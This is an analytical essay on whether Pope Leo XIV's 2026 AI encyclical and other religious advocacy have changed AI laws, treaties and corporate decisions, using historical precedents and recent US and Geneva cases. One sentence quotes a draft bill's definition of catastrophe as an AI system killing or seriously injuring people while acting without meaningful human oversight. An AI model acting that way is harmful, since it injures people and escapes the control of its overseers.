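Politicians have met religious leaders to discuss AI, and have quoted and praised them, but there is little evidence so far that this has changed any government's decisions. Leo published his encyclical only in May 2026, and six months is a short time to pass a law, let alone agree a treaty. Advocates also like to count friendly meetings as successes, so it helps to define success beforehand.

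### Four kinds of effect

A religious body can affect policy in four ways:

- access: officials meet its representatives or read what they send;
- citation: politicians quote or praise it in public;
- a place on the agenda: a legislature or ministry spends time on a subject because the religious body raised it;
- a changed decision: a law, treaty, veto or contract comes out differently.

Anyone who claims that a religious body changed a policy decision should be able to show that the decision came after the body spoke, that there is a documented link between the two, and that officials would probably have decided differently if the body had not spoken. The link could be a meeting with the person who drafted a clause, or a clause that repeats the body's unusual wording.

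When an AI law follows a religious statement, the timing alone is very little evidence that the statement influenced policymakers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a Computer & Communications Industry Association count of 131 AI laws enacted by American states in 2025, or about one every three days. At that rate, some state will enact an AI law within a week of almost any speech by a pope.

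The hardest thing to show is that officials would have decided differently without religious bodies' influence, because child-safety groups, trade unions and several governments were already asking for much of what Leo wants. Good evidence would be a legislator who voted against her party and donors and said her bishop had persuaded her, or a law containing a demand that only religious bodies had made. This standard will miss some real influence, since a senator who grew up with Catholic social teaching may support an audit rule without thinking of the pope.

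### A minimum wage in Oregon

Transformer credits *Rerum novarum* with helping to inspire child labour laws, shorter working hours and Europe's Christian Democratic parties. But labour reforms like these had begun before the encyclical appeared in 1891, and its influence is easier to trace in a later, more limited law.

John Ryan, an American priest and economist, developed Leo XIII's argument about unjust wages in *A Living Wage* (1906). He taught at the Minnesota seminary where Edwin O'Hara trained. O'Hara became a priest in Portland, Oregon, where he led a committee that studied working women's pay and proposed a minimum-wage law. Oregon adopted one in 1913. O'Hara then chaired the commission that set the wages, and an employer's lawsuit against him reached the US Supreme Court. The justices split four to four in 1917, which left the law in force.

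The route of religious influence is very clear here, but the evidence that it changed the decision is weaker. Massachusetts had passed a milder law in 1912, California and Washington adopted their own in 1913, and secular reformers had campaigned alongside O'Hara. Oregon would probably have had a minimum wage within a few years anyway, though perhaps one that was harder to enforce. Even in this fairly good example, the process took 22 years and depended on the persistence of two priests.

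Similar wording can also suggest an influence that may not exist. In 1907 the Australian judge H. B. Higgins set a minimum wage that would keep a worker in "frugal comfort", a phrase that also appears in an English translation of the encyclical. Historians disagree about whether he took the phrase from that translation.

The Christian Democratic parties had older roots. German Catholics founded the Centre Party in 1870, and Belgian Catholics won power in 1884. In *The Rise of Christian Democracy in Europe* (1996), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that such parties grew out of the Church's conflicts with liberal governments, often over schools, and that the bishops had not wanted independent parties. Leo XIII wrote in 1901 that "Christian democracy" should refer to good works among the people, without any political meaning. But his encyclical gave the parties and the Catholic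 trade unions much of their thinking on wages and welfare, and after 1945 Christian Democrats governed much of western Europe. This effect was large, but it took half a century and the pope had not planned it.

### *Laudato si'* and the Paris agreement

Francis wanted *Laudato si'* to influence the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015, and he told reporters that January that he hoped to publish it well beforehand. Several leaders mentioned him at the conference, which reached an agreement, and Church officials have since given the encyclical some of the credit.

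The largest pledges came too early for the encyclical to have influenced them. European Union leaders had agreed on their emissions target in October 2014, and the United States and China had announced theirs in November, seven months before the encyclical was published. Small island states had been asking for a limit of 1.5 degrees of warming since before Francis became pope. The Holy See attended the conference only as an observer. Francis may have made it easier for some governments to sign, but it is hard to identify a clause or pledge that depended on him.

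Access to a political leader can achieve little. On 24 May 2017 Francis received President Trump at the Vatican and gave him a copy of *Laudato si'*. Eight days later, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris agreement.

### Vance and Trump

Vice-President JD Vance has spoken more warmly of the Church's role in AI than any other senior American official. According to Transformer, he told the journalist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that the US government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI but that he thought the Church was. Later that year, an unnamed State Department official told Transformer that the department was talking to the Vatican ahead of the encyclical.

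Vance praised the encyclical the day after its launch. He said that if people come through the AI age successfully, it will be "in large part" because of moral leadership from the pope and the Church (The Straits Times, *US V-P Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’*). He had not read the whole text but had seen summaries and excerpts (Guldogan, 2026, *US vice president praises Pope Leo’s AI warnings*).

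These remarks are strong evidence that Vance cites the Church, but they do not commit him to any policy. They could even excuse doing nothing, because a politician who leaves morality to the Church may conclude that the government's job is to help industry grow. Vance has often warned that too much regulation could strangle AI. On 2 June, a week after Vance praised the encyclical, Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily with national security agencies. Leo had asked for independent oversight, which a company cannot decline. *America* magazine describes the order as mostly about cybersecurity and generally optimistic about AI's effect on the economy.

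Devan Patel, a consultant who attended the launch, is more hopeful in the Washington Examiner article *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026). He points to bills in Congress that would make AI developers protect minors and give parents more control over chatbots. But he says only that Leo's views "already" overlap with these proposals, not that Congress was responding to the encyclical, which was then two weeks old. Patel also concedes that Leo's worries about concentrated wealth and power are in tension with a deregulatory agenda that has benefited many technology executives.

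Trump has moved further from Leo since then. On 14 September, he used the word "hoax" in a phone call that Nvidia's chief executive took on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, according to *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning* in Angelus News. He has also called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" by his political opponents, The Korea Times reports.

Trump did agree with President Xi of China that month to explore a way to notify each other about AI incidents that affect national security. That is a small step towards the international cooperation Leo wants. But the two presidents met before Leo told reporters that experts' fears were not "fake news", and both governments had their own security reasons for agreeing. The evening before Leo's remark, Trump had dinner with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who also wants AI development to slow down.

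### The fights over state AI laws

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws is a better test because Congress has made several decisions about it. The table lists the main steps and what religious bodies had done by the time of each.

| Date | What politicians did | What religious bodies had done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Six Catholic bishops had written to Congress on 9 June about AI in general |
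| December 2025 | House leaders failed to add pre-emption to a defence bill; Trump then signed an order against state AI laws | 43 faith leaders had written to Congress against pre-emption in November |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard | The encyclical was still two months away |
| 4 June 2026 | Two House members published a draft that would freeze some state laws for three years | Leo had published the encyclical, and American Jesuits had written to Congress about it |
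| 19 November 2026 | One of the two proposed letting stronger state laws survive | Catholic bishops had visited Congress in September, largely about children |

The bishops' letter came three weeks before the Senate vote on pre-emption, but the timing is weak evidence of influence because the letter addressed other questions. USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025) describes it as a request for a regulatory framework based on ethical principles. It covered work, health care, schools, weapons and energy, and the bishops' own summary, USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence*, does not mention pre-emption.

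The fight was also closer than the final vote. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed to a shorter moratorium with exceptions, then withdrew her support the night before the vote. She said the measure could let technology companies continue to exploit children, creators and conservatives, and that Congress should first pass protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. After she withdrew, almost nobody defended the moratorium. Anyone who claims credit for the vote should therefore be able to show how they influenced Blackburn or the people she listened to.

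Faith leaders have a stronger claim to have influenced policymakers in December, because their letter addressed the exact question before Congress. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank and one of the groups working on the issue, commissioned the YouGov poll that found most voters opposed pre-emption. Michael Toscano, the Catholic writer who directs its technology programme, told Transformer that many of the administration's staff, especially religious ones, were disappointed with the administration's approach to AI.

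But opponents of pre-emption had already won in July without the faith leaders' letter. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the result to a coalition of child-safety groups, allies of Trump such as Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders. It mentions no religious body. This suggests that the faith leaders joined a side that was already winning, though one journalist's list can leave people out and some child-safety campaigners are devout. The faith leaders also did not persuade Trump. He sided with the industry, according to Semafor's *Debatable*, and in his order of 11 December he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

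The June 2026 draft came closer to what Leo had asked for. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the largest AI developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to company records, staff and systems, and companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In exchange, states could not legislate for three years on how developers build AI, though they could still regulate how people use it.

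Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published this draft ten days after the encyclical. It was 269 pages long, so they must have written most of it before the encyclical came out. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers cases where an AI system kills or seriously injures more than 50 people while acting without meaningful human oversight. Such a case is closer to the campaigners' main fear than to anything in Leo's text.

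The two introduced a narrower bill in July, and on 19 November Trahan proposed turning its pre-emption clause into a "floor", so that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. A Catholic could defend this on grounds of subsidiarity, since it lets lower authorities do more. But Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had argued for a federal floor a year earlier. The midterm elections also explain the change much better. On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

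Chris Kellerman, the Jesuit who wrote his order's letter to Congress, told the magazine America that Pope Leo does not address whether federal law should pre-empt state law. A legislator who wanted to follow Leo could therefore vote either way.

### What the bishops want from Congress

Catholic organisations have tried to put the encyclical on Congress's agenda. On 2 June the Jesuits offered Congress a shorter guide to the encyclical's policy suggestions and planned to follow up with meetings. On 17 June three theologians, including Charles Camosy, discussed the encyclical at a briefing in the Capitol (Boston College's *Congressional briefing on ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*).

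Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, reports that the encyclical was coming up in conversations about children and work in Congress and state legislatures. Her evidence comes from Catholic policy experts, who are likely to notice such conversations and have an interest in their success. McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, reports that Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed the encyclical by September.

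The bishops made their most concrete request on 16 September, when more than a dozen of them went to the Capitol to press for the Kids Online Safety Act (Scanlon, 2026, *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*). Earlier that day, they had been among about thirty bishops who spent two and a half hours with technology experts from four companies, The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) reports. The bishops also set up an AI task force under Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose, who says it will advocate for legislation and report to the Vatican's commission.

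The act would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. Senators introduced it in 2022, and the Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. The bishops could still help get the act through the House, though they did not put it on the agenda. If it passes, representatives who opposed it before September, especially those from districts with many Catholics, will be the people to ask about the bishops' influence.

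The bishops will have to check what else is in the bill. In March, the White House and House Republican leaders were planning to add pre-emption of state AI laws to a package of children's safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. A bishop who urged Congress to pass such a package would be supporting online protections for children, but also the pre-emption that 43 faith leaders wrote to oppose.

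### Legislators and treaties outside the United States

On 21 August, Leo addressed lawmakers from many countries at a meeting with the International Catholic Legislators Network. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, Leo XIV (2026) told them that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He wanted laws that protect privacy, prevent exploitation and require transparency, with oversight at local, national and international levels. He also warned that poorer nations could come to depend on richer ones for AI, which might become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism".

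The legislators could act on this advice, but Leo named no bill and set no deadline, and his advice was general enough to support almost any moderate AI law. In a year or two, a researcher could check its effect by comparing the bills that network members sponsored before and after August with those sponsored by colleagues from the same parties who did not attend.

Italy's government has unusually close ties to the Vatican on AI. In January 2024 it made Paolo Benanti chairman of a commission on AI and the news media. In April Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister, cited the Rome Call when she announced that Francis would attend the G7. Italy's national AI law, passed in September 2025, reserves decisions about law, facts and evidence in court cases to human judges, much as a Catholic participant in the Minerva Dialogues had wanted.

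Benanti's post makes a connection plausible. But the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already treats AI in the courts as high-risk and says that humans must make the final decisions there. Italian judges also had an obvious interest in the rule. Negotiators settled the Act's main terms on 8 December 2023, days before the Vatican released Francis's appeal for a treaty.

Governments have since adopted a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the Holy See was one of eleven non-members that took part in the negotiations. But work on the text had begun before Francis made his appeal. Governments also kept campaign groups out of the drafting sessions, so outsiders cannot easily tell which words the Vatican's delegates proposed. The treaty excludes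 national defence, so it does little about autonomous weapons. It also gives each country some choice in how it applies the rules to private companies, so it may not do much about corporate power.

The Vatican's requests at the United Nations often match what others have already said. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, who heads the Secretariat of State, has warned that the future of humanity is at risk and that no country can deal with AI alone. The Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24, citing Reuters, adds that Leo was preparing a speech for the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. UNESCO's members had already advised governments, in a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, not to give AI systems legal personality and not to leave life-and-death decisions to them, two of the points Leo made to scientists in October 2026.

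### The Geneva talks

The Holy See has been more specific about autonomous weapons, and for longer, than about any other subject in AI. Leo wanted steps towards a ban at a five-day review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November.

Its members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons, but left open whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft the instrument and may recommend making it a binding protocol. The experts had agreed on possible elements before the conference, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), so governments now have a text to work from. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a legally binding agreement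 by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark complained that governments had again decided to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The 128 parties, including the Holy See, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The Holy See's delegation therefore has the same formal power as Russia's in Geneva, unlike in the General Assembly, but a veto only helps countries that don't want an agreement.

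WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* lists Pope Leo among those who had urged quick action. His appeal was well timed and the Holy See took part in the talks, but the outcome was the one the military powers preferred. The Holy See may have helped to prevent a weaker outcome, but there is no evidence of that in public reports of the talks.

Supporters could point instead to the seven countries that proposed negotiating binding rules: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. All except New Zealand have long Catholic traditions. Latin American and Caribbean governments had also called for a binding instrument at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, and the Philippines, another mostly Catholic country, hosted a regional meeting on the weapons that December. This pattern may reflect Vatican influence, but several of these countries have promoted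 disarmament for decades, and all seven except Belgium signed the UN ban on nuclear weapons. Their diplomats may simply agree with the Vatican's, and neither the countries nor the Vatican lose much by opposing weapons they were unlikely to build.

The Holy See could have more influence if governments leave the consensus system. Talks on cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area, stalled under the same convention in 2006. Norway invited willing countries to negotiate elsewhere, and the Holy See joined the small group of states that steered the process. In December 2008, more than 90 governments signed a treaty banning cluster bombs, and the Holy See ratified it the same day. This is a better precedent for Vatican diplomacy than Paris because the Holy See helped run the negotiations.

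It also shows the limits of that route. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined the ban, and Lithuania left it in 2025 because it feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could still make such weapons harder to sell or to use without embarrassment, but it would not disarm the armies that have the most of them.

### Companies and the Church's own decisions

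The most plausible example of companies following the Vatican's advice is from June 2020. IBM and Microsoft had signed the Rome Call, which asked for facial recognition to be regulated, that February. In June, IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law.

The companies would very probably have done this without the Vatican, although the timing fits and their signatures are a documented link between them. Americans were then protesting against the police killing of George Floyd, and researchers had shown that facial recognition systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Amazon, which had not signed the Call, suspended police use of its own facial recognition software in the same week.

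Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a more promising case, because three Catholics, including a senior Vatican official, commented on it before publication. To show that their comments changed it, the company could publish them with an earlier draft. Christopher Olah spoke frankly at the encyclical's launch about incentives that can "conflict with doing the right thing" (quoted in Wagman, 2026), but he promised nothing that an outsider could check.

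The Church affects AI policy most directly where it sets the rules itself. Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* reports that the Vatican has issued AI rules for its own territory that require systems to be ethical and transparent and forbid manipulative or discriminatory uses. Vatican City has fewer than a thousand residents, so the rules matter mainly as an example to others.

The American bishops control more money. In November 2026 they approved new guidelines that bar their conference from investing in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person", according to Mint's *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections*. Other Catholic institutions use the same guidelines. One church selling its shares would have little effect on a large AI company, and the company could argue for years about what dignity requires.

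Catholic hospitals may have more bargaining power, because they treat more than one in seven American patients each day. A hospital group could refuse to buy a system for ranking patients until the supplier let independent auditors test it. It could also insist that its records be kept in a format other suppliers could read. Those terms would address the dependence Leo describes without requiring Congress to act first.
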